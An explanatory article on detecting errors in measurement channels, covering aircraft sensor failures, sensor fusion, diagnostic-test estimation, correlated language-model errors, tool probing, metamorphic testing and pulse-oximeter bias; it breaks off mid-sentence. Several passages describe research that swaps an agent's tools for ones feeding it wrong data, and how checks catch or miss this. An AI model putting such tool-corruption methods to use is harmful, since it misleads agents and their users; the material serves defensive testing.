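| Event | Independent errors | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| A given channel is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| The majority of three is wrong | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| The majority of five is wrong | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| All three are wrong | 0.01% | 3.0% |

An engineer who tests the channels one at a time will measure a 5% error rate in both columns. Adding more channels of the same kind cannot bring the error rate below 3%. Unanimous agreement is also much less reassuring, because all three channels are wrong together 240 times as often.

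These averages can hide a situation in which the vote always fails. If the shared cause is a type of weather that occurs 3% of the time, the majority is wrong every time in that weather and in about one case in 800 the rest of the time.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, had three airspeed probes, each connected to its own computer. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes over the Atlantic, making the aircraft's speed data unreliable. The probes had electric heaters, but a high enough concentration of ice crystals can overwhelm the heaters, usually for a minute or two.

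The flight-control computers normally used the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the others, the computers dropped it and averaged the remaining two. If those two disagreed, they dropped both. The computers also switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections if the speed they were using fell by more than 30 knots in one second. This last check can catch a sudden failure even when all three probes fail together and their readings still agree.

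These checks detected a problem, so the autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to the mode with fewer protections. But the comparison could not supply the correct speed, and the pilots had to fly without it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft hit the sea within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board.

### Two frozen sensors against one

An Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan, France, in November 2008 after two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze. Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (2016) reproduces the findings of the BEA, the French accident investigator. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze during the flight, leaving them stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Because they froze at almost the same time and angle, the monitoring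 system gave no warning.

The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check its automatic stall protection. The protection never activated because the two sensors still showed an angle typical of cruising flight. The third sensor was working and set off the stall warning, but the crew lost control, and all seven people on board died.

The aircraft also ran a residual test, comparing two estimates of its weight. One computer subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight, while another inferred the weight from the angle of attack. At a fixed angle, lift rises with the square of speed, so with the angle reading stuck, a 10% fall in speed would make the aircraft seem about 19% lighter. The mismatch triggered a message to check the aircraft's weight, but the crew did not notice it. The message did not identify the sensors as the cause, since a wrong weight entered before take-off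 could also produce a mismatch.

Lemme describes the accident as two bad sensors outvoting a good one. The BEA's findings support part of this account: two sensors froze, a third worked, and the protection failed. They do not state that the computers rejected the third sensor.

A later incident provides clearer evidence. On November 5, 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing after leaving Bilbao when angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German accident investigator, the angle that activates the stall protection gets smaller as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and it had fallen to 4.2 degrees when the crew disconnected the autopilot. The frozen readings were above that, so the computers treated the aircraft as too close to a stall and pushed its nose down. It was soon descending at 4,000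 feet per minute.

About a minute after the crew disconnected the autopilot, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one that had not frozen. They compared each sensor's reading with the average of all three. Under this rule, when two sensors agree and the third differs, the third reaches the limit for rejection first. For example, if two sensors show 4.5 degrees and the third shows 1.5, the average is 3.5, which is 2 degrees from the third reading but only 1 from the others.

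However, this vote did not start the descent. As long as the computers accepted sensors 1 and 2, they based their calculations on those two and used sensor 3 only as a check. If the A320 at Perpignan followed the same rule, its working sensor could not have activated the protection even if the computers had never rejected it.

The A321's crew stopped the descent and pulled back on the stick for most of an hour to keep the nose up. They switched off the unit that processed sensor 3, but it made no difference. Technicians on the ground then looked at the three values and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. When the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, the protection stopped and the autopilot worked again. All three sensors were the same model, and European regulators later made airlines replace some models that were more vulnerable to harsh weather.

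### Cameras, radar and lidar

Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to share a weakness than sensors of the same model. Fog can hide a car from every camera on a vehicle, but it barely affects radar.

Combining camera and radar data, known as sensor fusion, is most accurate when the software gives more weight to whichever sensor is more reliable at the time. Suppose a camera measures the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 1 metre in clear air and 10 metres in fog, while the radar's typical error is 2 metres in both. If the errors are independent and average zero, the best method weights each measurement by one divided by the square of its typical error.

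| Conditions | Weight on the camera | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 80% | 0.9 m |
| Fog, and the software recognises it | 4% | 2.0 m |
| Fog, and the software uses its clear-air weights | 80% | 8.0 m |

In the last row, the car would do much better with radar alone. Adding a sensor can therefore make the result worse than using the better sensor alone, unless the software can tell when each one has become unreliable. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's software can do this.

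Supporters of camera-only driving, the approach Tesla took when it removed radar from its cars, argue that extra sensors create conflicts that software may resolve wrongly. Radar reflects strongly from metal signs and bridges that don't block the road, so a car that relies on its radar may brake unnecessarily. Cameras also cost less than a full set of different sensors, and people drive mainly by sight.

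When two sensors disagree, a system has to trade missed detections against false alarms. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 20% of stopped cars and a radar misses 10%, independently. A vehicle that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will miss only 2%, but it will also brake for every false alarm from either one. A vehicle that brakes only when both report an obstacle will have far fewer false alarms but miss 28%, more than either sensor would miss alone.

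Removing the radar ends the disagreements, but the camera still makes errors and the car has one fewer way to detect them. Which sensor is more credible also depends on the conditions. If the software detects fog, there is good reason to trust the radar when it reports an obstacle the camera can't see. The argument for using only cameras is stronger in clear weather, when the camera seldom misses a car and more of the disagreements come from the radar's false alarms.

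The IIHS braking tests and Waymo's safety record cannot settle whether radar helps, because cars with different sensors also run different software. A fairer test would be to train the same driving software with and without radar, then compare the two versions in fog, glare and clear weather, counting both missed obstacles and needless braking.

### Estimating accuracy without a reference

When no trustworthy reference measurement exists, the pattern of agreement between channels can sometimes show how accurate each one is. Statisticians Hui and Walter published a method for estimating the accuracy of medical tests this way in 1980, and veterinary researchers still use it. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* describes how it works.

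Researchers give two tests to every animal in two populations. They want to know six quantities: each test's detection rate (the share of infected animals it flags), each test's false-alarm rate (the share of healthy animals it flags), and the share of infected animals in each population. Every animal gets one of four combinations of results. The four frequencies in a population add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. Two populations therefore give six equations, which can determine the six unknowns.

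For example, if p is the share of infected animals, S1 and S2 are the detection rates and F1 and F2 the false-alarm rates, the share of animals that test positive on both is

p × S1 × S2 + (1 - p) × F1 × F2.

The method needs the infection to be more common in one population than in the other. It also needs the tests' errors to be independent given the truth. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains this to mean that, once an animal's true status is known, one test's result gives no further information about the other's. Finally, each test must be equally accurate in both populations. A channel that is biased in a particular situation is likely to break this last assumption if that situation is more common in one population than in the other.

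In an invented example of what can go wrong, two alarms monitor patients in populations A and B for low oxygen. Alarm 1 detects 90% of cases in A but 60% in B. The last two columns give the solution to the Hui-Walter equations for the resulting frequencies.

| Quantity | Truth, A | Truth, B | Estimate, A | Estimate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with low oxygen | 40% | 10% | 37% | 6% |
| Alarm 1, detection rate | 90% | 60% | 96% | 96% |
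| Alarm 1, false-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Alarm 2, detection rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Alarm 2, false-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 13% | 13% |

Alarm 1 appears to detect 96% of cases in both populations, which is more than it truly detects in either. The estimate leaves out many of the cases that alarm 1 missed in B and treats some of alarm 2's correct warnings there as false alarms. Before rounding, the estimates reproduce all the observed frequencies exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the mistake.

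With three tests, researchers can study each population separately and no longer have to assume that the tests are equally accurate across populations. Each population then has seven unknowns: three detection rates, three false-alarm rates and the share of cases. Three tests have eight possible combinations of results, which give seven independent frequencies. But the method still assumes that the tests' errors are independent given the truth.

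Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have low oxygen. Alarms 1 and 2 share a weakness and detect the same 120 of them, while alarm 3 detects 180, including 108 of those 120. None of the alarms raises false alarms. Solving the equations would then give only 120 patients with low oxygen and make alarms 1 and 2 appear perfect. The 72 patients whom only alarm 3 detected would count as its false alarms, so it would appear less accurate than the other two, although it is the best of the three.

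Adding a fourth test helps because four tests in one population give 15 independent frequencies for only nine unknowns. Researchers can use some of the surplus to estimate how far the tests share errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* did this for four tests on sheep and goats. Two of the tests measured the same biological process, so the researchers allowed for correlation between those tests' errors. They assumed that these errors were independent of the other two tests' errors, based on their knowledge of how the tests work.

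The method can also require a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* simulated two tests in two populations and found that estimating a 70% detection rate to within about 5 points took 50,000 samples.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A developer can put the same question to several language models and take the majority answer, or have one model check another's work. Both approaches work best if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349.

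On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. If every pair either made a shared mistake or picked wrong answers at random, shared mistakes would account for about 40% of the cases where both models were wrong on the smaller leaderboard and 34% on the larger one.

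Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but models from different companies didn't always err independently. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and, where they had the data, shared designs. A developer who replaces weak models with strong ones will therefore have fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may coincide.

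Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If an answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and the benchmark will count it as a shared mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. Such questions could be especially misleading, or the answer key could be wrong.

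Taking a majority vote can give worse results than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, which the study interprets as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

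Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to screen job applicants, with each employer interviewing the top quarter. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had picked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Not all of this gap comes from error, because accurate models should reject the same unsuitable applicants.

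Using one model to check another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader. The grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. For agents that use tools, even two models with independent errors would not be enough if both relied on the same faulty data. Repeated checks in ToxicBench failed in this way, returning altered results. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the errors of each pairing of model and grader against questions with known answers.

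## How can an agent test a channel by probing it or by sampling reference measurements?

An agent can probe a channel with inputs whose correct readings it already knows, or it can obtain reference measurements for a sample of real cases. Either method can reveal a bias that the channel's readings alone would not show. But the result holds only for situations like the ones tested, so an agent will miss a bias if it tests only where the channel is accurate.

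### Questions with known answers

An agent that doubts a channel can give it an input whose correct output is known, such as 12 × 12 for a calculator or melting ice for a thermometer. Many devices also have a built-in self-test, which feeds a known signal into their own circuits. This checks only the parts that the signal passes through. An oximeter could pass a self-test of its LEDs and detector and still overstate blood oxygen in people with dark skin, because that error arises in the finger.

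Known answers are harder to get for a database or a search tool. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore records a tool's answers to as many as 512 queries while somebody still trusts it. Before an agent uses the tool later, a program repeats a random, secret selection of those queries and rejects the tool if the answers don't match. The researchers tested this on 77 tools, ten of which had a replacement that gave agents wrong data. The check never rejected an unaffected tool. For eight of the ten, the replacement passed 15.4% of the time with 8 queries, 0.6% with 32, and never with 64 or more.

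The other two replacements passed every time, because none of the recorded queries triggered the faulty behaviour. One tool worked on data the agent had stored earlier in its task, but the probes queried data that nobody had stored.

In a trial with an agent, the replacements corrupted 15 of 16 tasks without the check and 9 with it. The remaining wrong data came from tools with this kind of blind spot. The benchmark scored every task as a success with or without the check, so its score would not have revealed the problem.

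This method detects only changes. If a catalogue has always ignored a misnamed filter, it will return the same wrong count in the recording and in every later check. To catch that error, the agent needs an independent answer, such as a person's count of a small set of records. But tools do change. Over eleven weeks, Chen and colleagues found that 7 of 59 real tools gave new responses although their version numbers had not changed. Three of the seven were weather tools with legitimate new content, so a changed answer justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a fault.

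If a tool is wrong on a share φ of queries, the chance that m random probes all miss the fault is (1 - φ)^m. For a tool that is wrong on 5% of queries, 8 probes miss the fault 66% of the time, and the agent needs 59 probes to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The formula assumes that the probes resemble the queries the agent will make. For example, a calculator that fails only on numbers above a million will pass every test that uses small numbers.

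### Testing by moving

A robot can also test its sensors by moving. When a camera turns, a rock moves across the image, but a damaged patch on the lens stays in the same place. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, simulated a spacecraft using this idea near an asteroid. Its software chose turns that should produce clearly different results depending on whether a bad image came from fast relative motion, a damaged camera, or a view with too little visible detail.

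When the fault was severe, every method identified it within 0.4 seconds, including the passive ones. When it was mild, only the method that chose its turns found the cause, and random turns did worse. The software relied on 30 simulated examples of each fault, so its designers had to know in advance what each fault would look like. It also assumed that only one fault was present at a time.

*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used a real robot arm's own commands as the test. A model predicts what a camera will see after each command, and software works out which distortion of the commands would best explain what the camera actually saw. The software found an offset in the base joint that the joint sensors had not registered. Correcting for the offset cut the arm's reach error from 36–38 millimetres to 3.0–5.5 millimetres.

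A program that checks only the total prediction error could miss such a fault. If a fault makes the arm move less than commanded, the error can even fall, because the model predicts small movements more accurately. Li and colleagues instead look for the pattern of error that a distorted command would cause.

Their method can miss small offsets because the model's own errors vary from one session to the next and can look just like an offset. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, an offset smaller than this variation can't be detected within a session, however many movements the arm makes. Recording some movements in the same session while the arm is known to be working properly removes this limit, but that requires a trusted starting point, as the recorded tool answers do.

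Testing by movement also takes time. In *AI Space Cortex* (2025), an experimental space robot detected a misaligned arm and recalibrated it through 38 rounds of active learning. This took 31 of the mission's 39 minutes.

### Queries that must agree

An agent can sometimes detect an error without knowing any right answer, by asking questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. For example, suppose the misnamed filter in the catalogue that returned 240 samples, when only 60 met both conditions, was meant to separate frozen samples from unfrozen ones. The agent gets 240 samples when it asks for frozen ones, 240 when it asks for unfrozen ones, and 240 when it drops the filter. The first two counts should add up to the third, so at least one count is wrong.

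Whether a test detects a fault depends on the relation it checks. For example, adding a condition to a search should never raise the count, but the faulty catalogue passes this check because its count is 240 both with and without the condition.

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. A 1998 report, now available as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), proposed using the result of one apparently successful test to design the next. A survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), explains that the method checks relations among several runs of a program instead of comparing each output with a known answer. A violation reveals a fault because a correct program must satisfy the relation, but passing is only weak evidence that the program is correct, since a faulty one may pass too.

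Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, applied the idea to planning problems that language models had translated into mathematical models. One of their tests raises the available budget and solves the problem again. A bigger budget can't make the best plan worse, so a mathematical model whose best plan gets worse is wrong. Their tests flagged none of the correct models and caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error. An alternative method, which flags a model if its answer barely changes when an input changes a lot, wrongly flagged 54.9% of the correct models.

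They also proved that tests like these will always miss some errors. If a model multiplies every cost by the same factor, all its answers remain consistent with each other. This is harmless in their setting because the cheapest plan is still the cheapest, but it would not be harmless for an agent that compares a price with a fixed budget. Any test that changes one number at a time will miss a wrong unit on a single cost, but swapping two items that should be interchangeable can reveal it.

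Relations about language are less strict than relations about budgets. Replacing a word with a synonym should usually leave a sentence's sentiment unchanged, but synonyms are rarely exact. A violation may therefore be a false alarm, and an agent that discarded a tool after any violation would sometimes discard a good one.

An agent can often test a software tool by getting the same information through two routes and checking that the results agree. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* reports 91 silent failures in 15 biology tools. In one of them, a database left the organism blank when a program requested the details of one of its models, although the organism appeared elsewhere on the database's website, such as in search results. Comparing the two routes exposes the gap. An agent could also ask which genes belong to a pathway, then ask which pathways contain one of those genes and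 check that the original pathway is listed. In *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026), a test sometimes succeeded through one web service but exposed a fault through another meant to do the same job.

Language agents sometimes make such checks without prompting. *When Tools Lie* (2026) gives two examples from a test with corrupted mathematics tools. Claude Sonnet used a tool to evaluate 2x² - 2 at x = 3 and received 88/5. It noticed that the answer should be 16 and repeated the call, which then returned 16. Claude Haiku received only one solution to a quadratic equation, so it factored the expression itself and found both. Repeating the call worked because the fault had gone away, but factoring would have worked even if the tool had repeated its error. Tao and Yin point out that counting an agent's extra tool calls doesn't show whether it checked anything, since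 it may have looked at unrelated rows or consulted the same unreliable source.

### How many reference measurements?

No relation of this kind will reveal that an oximeter reads 1.5 points too high in some patients. For that, somebody has to compare readings with reference measurements. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, the number of independent pairs required is about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 4 / 1.5)² = 56.

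The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of audits of an unbiased channel. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a true bias of 1.5 points. Because the bias is squared, smaller biases take many more pairs to detect. A bias of 0.6 points, the smallest skin-tone shift in EXAKT, would take about 350 pairs.

The cost rises much faster if the bias affects only 5% of cases and the auditor doesn't know which.

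| Audit | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Sample only the affected group | 56 |
| Sample everyone at random, then examine the group separately | 1,120 |
| Sample everyone at random, with no record of the group | 22,300 |

The second figure is 56 divided by 0.05. The third is so large because the audit can measure only the overall average error, which is 5% of 1.5, or 0.075 points. Targeted sampling needs by far the fewest reference measurements, which is why EXAKT recruited more patients with darker skin. But it works only if someone already suspects that skin tone matters.

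Audits need more pairs than the formula gives, because repeated measurements from the same patient are correlated. If an auditor takes ten pairs from each patient, and differences between patients account for 30% of the variance, the number of pairs needed rises 3.7-fold, from 56 to about 207. Martin and colleagues planned for 900 patients and 10,800 pairs to have at least a 90% chance of detecting a 1.5-point difference in bias between intermediate and dark skin. They needed so many partly because they were spreading the pairs over five oximeter models, and because measuring a difference in bias between groups takes more data than measuring the bias in one group.

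### When only the alarming readings get checked

The calculation assumes that the auditor chooses cases without regard to their errors. In practice, people mostly check the readings that look bad, which causes the verification bias described earlier. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people are scanned for cancer and some then have a biopsy, the reference test.

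| Scan | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate among those with a biopsy to everyone with the same scan result. That gives 100 × 50/75 = 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 400 × 5/40 = 50 among those with normal ones, so the scan detects only 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The correction raises the share of people without cancer who have a normal scan from 58% to 91%.

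The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are no more likely to have cancer than those who didn't. Doctors often violate this assumption by choosing patients who look ill for biopsy. If the 360 people with normal scans and no biopsy had a cancer rate of 5% instead of 12.5%, the true detection rate would be about 74%, and the "corrected" figure of 57% would be too low. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that when referral depends on other patient information, even the estimated shares of positive and negative results that are correct become unreliable. Analysts can apply the correction separately to groups of patients with similar symptoms, but only if somebody recorded the symptoms. Newer methods, such as the one in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof,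 2025), give more precise estimates in some settings but rely on the same kind of assumption.

The correction also becomes unstable when checks find few missed cases. In the example, each cancer found after a normal scan stands for ten, because only one in ten people with normal scans had a biopsy. If the biopsies had found two such cancers, the corrected detection rate would have been 77%, and with one it would have been 87%. With none it would have been 100%, however many cancers the scan had missed. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100% because its checks found no missed cases. Finding one missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%.

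If nobody ever checks reassuring readings, no formula can correct for the errors among them. An agent can avoid this by ordering a reference measurement for a small random share of the readings that look fine, and recording each case's chance of being chosen. Because the selection is random, the assumption behind the correction holds by design. Ethics and cost limit this kind of sampling in medicine, where an arterial blood test, for example, is painful. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* notes that doctors rarely take arterial samples from children outside critical care. Its finding that 21.1% of Black children had low oxygen despite a normal reading therefore applies to very ill children, and the rate in an ordinary ward could be quite different.

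### Situations that nobody has named

Unlike targeted audits, random audits can reveal a problem situation that nobody suspected. To find one, the auditor can train a simple model to predict the size of the error from everything on record, such as age, blood pressure, time of day or type of query. A decision tree, for example, splits the cases by whichever question best separates large errors from small ones, then splits each group again. If one branch, say patients with low blood pressure and cold hands, has an average error of 2 points, it is a candidate for a situation in which the channel is systematically wrong.

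Many groups flagged by a search will be flukes. If an agent tests 200 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about ten will look biased even if the channel has no bias. The agent can use a stricter threshold, but allowing for 200 groups raises the number of pairs needed in the affected group from 56 to about 145, and a random audit would need about 2,900 pairs to include that many from a group that makes up 5% of cases. Alternatively, the agent can take 56 new pairs from the suspect group and test only that group.

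Multicalibration makes the search part of training a prediction model. The monitoring program that assigned a 10.5% risk to every patient with a reading of 94% was calibrated overall, but not for Black or White patients separately. A multicalibrated program's predicted risks must approximately match the actual rates within every group in a large collection, at each level of predicted risk. The groups may overlap, so the collection can include older patients, patients with cold hands, and older patients with cold hands.

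The training algorithm repeatedly looks for a group and a predicted risk where the actual rate differs from the prediction by more than a set tolerance, then shifts the predictions for those cases. In the example, it would raise the Black patients' predicted risk towards 14% and lower the White patients' towards 7%. Each correction reduces the average squared error by at least a minimum amount, so the process must end. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Úrsula Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) proves that for any collection of large groups, there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the rules that define the groups.

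The algorithm can find a group that nobody suspected in advance, but only if the recorded data is enough to identify it. If a hospital doesn't record skin tone, the algorithm can find the affected patients only through other data that correlates with skin tone. The algorithm must also be trained on true outcomes. If it were trained on a log in which doctors checked only the alarming readings, it would calibrate every group to the wrong rates.

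### Why no audit covers every case

A patient might reasonably ask for a guarantee about her own reading rather than about large groups. Some statistical methods put a range around each prediction and guarantee, with almost no assumptions about the data, that the range will contain the true value in, say, 90% of cases. This guarantee holds only on average, so a method could meet it by covering 94.7% of ordinary cases and none of the affected 5%.

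*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the known result that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about the data. When a situation includes continuous quantities such as skin tone, temperature and blood pressure, an audit contains no other case exactly like the one at hand. The channel could be accurate in every case the auditor checked and badly wrong in a narrow gap between them. Any range sure to cover that possibility is too wide to be useful. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews later work showing that some weaker guarantees are also hard to achieve, as well as methods that aim for approximate ones.

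How much this result matters in practice depends on what the auditor is willing to assume. Melanin's effect on red light changes gradually with skin tone, so an oximeter that is accurate at skin-tone angles of 10° and 12° is very unlikely to be 5 points off at 11°. An auditor who assumes this kind of gradual change can treat neighbouring cases as evidence. That assumption isn't safe for software, because a tool can work for every spelling of a filter's name but one. Rare situations are also easy to miss, since a random audit of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of including none from a situation that occurs once in 1,000.

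### Learning from what happens next

An agent can check a channel's readings against later outcomes, such as whether a delivery arrived or a patient recovered, without taking extra measurements. But the agent's actions based on those readings also change the outcomes, which makes them an imperfect reference.

Suppose complications occur in 20% of patients whose low oxygen goes untreated and in 5% of everyone else, including those treated in time. If the agent treats every patient with a low reading, 5% of them will have complications whether the readings were right or wrong, so it can't use their outcomes to detect false alarms. A shopping agent has the same problem when a stock feed wrongly reports that an item has sold out. It doesn't order the item, so it can't learn from a delivery that the item was in stock.

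Outcomes after reassuring readings provide some evidence of sensor error because the agent left those patients alone, but the evidence is weak. If 14% of patients with a reading of 94% in one group and 7% in another have dangerously low oxygen, their complication rates would be 7.1% and 6.05%. The agent would need to follow about 8,700 patients in each group to detect that difference with 80% power. Using blood tests to compare the rates of low oxygen directly would require only about 300 in each group.

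A clear difference in outcomes might still have another cause. Poor circulation, for example, can both harm a patient and disturb the oximeter. The hospital records that Wong and colleagues used did not include the oximeter's signal strength or brand, which would have helped to separate these two effects. The outcome studies in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* also defined harm in different ways, which makes their results hard to combine.

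An agent can remove much of the confounding by sometimes choosing its action at random. A shopping agent could occasionally order an item that the feed lists as sold out and see whether it arrives. Doctors can't withhold oxygen from a patient who seems to need it, so they can randomise only when they don't know which treatment is better. UK-ROX, the British trial through which EXAKT found its patients, compares different approaches to oxygen therapy where that was uncertain.

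## What should an agent do when it suspects a channel but cannot confirm the error?

An agent that suspects a channel can correct the reading, treat it as less certain, change the threshold at which it acts, or stop and ask for help. Correcting the reading requires knowing the most about the error. The other responses require less knowledge, but they cause false alarms, delay or work for other people. Ignoring the channel altogether also loses useful information in the situations where the channel is right.

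| Response | What the agent needs to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the reading | The size of the bias, and whether the situation applies | New errors if either is wrong |
| Widen the uncertainty | Roughly how large the error could be | Ranges too wide to settle a decision |
| Change the action threshold | The risk at each reading | More false alarms |
| Stop, slow down or ask | That the channel may be wrong | Delay, and someone else's time |

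### Correcting the reading

An agent corrects a reading by subtracting its estimate of the bias. The correction reduces the average error only if the estimate has the right sign and is less than twice the true bias. For example, an agent that subtracts 1.5 points when the true bias is 0.6 turns an overstatement of 0.6 into an understatement of 0.9.

The agent must also apply the correction to the right cases. Suppose an oximeter reads 1.5 points too high on dark skin and has no bias on light skin, and the agent misjudges the skin tone of 20% of each group. One in five dark-skinned patients keeps the full error, and one in five light-skinned patients gets a new error of -1.5 points.

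*Going beyond the means* suggested in 2023 that manufacturers could work out corrections for skin tone, age and other traits from paired SpO2 and SaO2 measurements. Its authors knew of no device that did so. Chan, Rathod and Franklin (2025), in *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models*, tested a correction in computer simulations of light travelling through skin. They added m, the share of melanin in the outer layer of skin, to a formula that converts the light ratio R into a reading:

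SpO2 = A × R² + (B + D × m²) × R + E

The other letters are constants fitted to the simulated data. The largest error fell from about 47% to 3%. But the team tested the formula on the same data they had used to fit it, and the simulated bias was far larger than the bias of about one percentage point that EXAKT measured in patients. A real oximeter might therefore improve much less. The device would also need to estimate melanin to within 5%. Chan and colleagues describe an earlier correction, based on the skin-tone angle, that reduced errors in darker skin but increased them in other skin tones.

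A blood test can show how far off the oximeter is for one patient, but the error changes within a day. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* compared pairs of measurements from the same patient on the same day. The difference between the first error and the second had a standard deviation of 4.1 points for White patients and 4.9 for Black patients. Subtracting the first error from the later reading would typically leave an error of 4 to 5 points.

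The first comparison is still a useful warning. Among White patients with a later reading of 92%, the chance of an SaO2 below 88% was 2.7% if the first comparison had shown little or no overstatement, and 32% if it had shown at least 2.5 points.

### The dispute over using race

Hospitals often record a patient's race but not their skin tone, so some doctors have suggested correcting pulse oximeter readings by race. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* tested the idea on 218,000 pairs of measurements from American intensive care units. The table shows how well an alarm would detect an SaO2 below 88%.

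| Patients | Alarm sounds below | Low-oxygen cases detected | False alarms among other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black | 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black | 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

Raising the alarm threshold for Black patients brings their detection rate close to White patients', but makes their false-alarm rate much higher. No threshold equalises both rates, because readings also vary more among Black patients. For Asian patients, shifting the threshold by one point nearly equalised both rates, though the data were sparse.

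An adjustment can be useful even if its results are unequal. The higher alarm would detect about a third more of the Black patients with low oxygen. The paper's other objections are to using race as a measure: a person may belong to more than one racial group, race is not the same as skin colour, and American medicine has used race-based corrections to justify giving Black patients less care.

*Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, a study of 579 patients at one hospital, found that skin colour varied widely within each self-reported race. Correcting oximeter readings by race would therefore subtract too much for lighter-skinned Black patients and nothing for dark-skinned patients of other races.

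Measuring skin tone would avoid that problem and might also reduce the scatter. If a racial category includes people with very different amounts of melanin, it combines different biases that look like noise. Measured skin tone could separate those biases, but it would not remove the noise that arises because melanin weakens the red light signal. It also would not help with every oximeter. The 579-patient study found no clinically significant link between pigment and error, so a hospital would need to test its own devices before correcting their readings.

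### Widening the uncertainty

An agent that can't correct a reading can report a range. With the error figures that Benner and colleagues used, a reading of 94% means that true oxygen saturation is probably between 84% and 100% for a Black patient and between 86% and 100% for a White patient. Both of these 95% ranges include healthy and dangerous levels. Reporting a range also makes no difference if the program that receives it uses only the middle value.

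Most oximeters show a single number. In a commentary in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick and colleagues argue that users underestimate how uncertain that number is. A device with a root-mean-square error of 2.3 points would pass the FDA's proposed accuracy test, yet even with no bias it would be wrong by more than 4.5 points about once in 20 readings. They suggest that devices could display their uncertainty in real time, and that doctors should not withhold care because of an absolute cut-off.

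Martin and colleagues recommend giving trends more weight than single readings, particularly in darker skin. A constant bias doesn't affect a trend. If an oximeter always reads 2 points too high, a fall in true saturation from 96% to 91% appears as a fall from 98% to 93%, also 5 points. But the oximeters they tested read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones, so they would show a smaller fall than the real one.

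### Moving the threshold

A hospital can leave the readings alone and change the level at which it acts. If its alarm for White patients is at 94%, where their risk of dangerously low oxygen is 7%, the formula given earlier shows where Black patients have the same risk:

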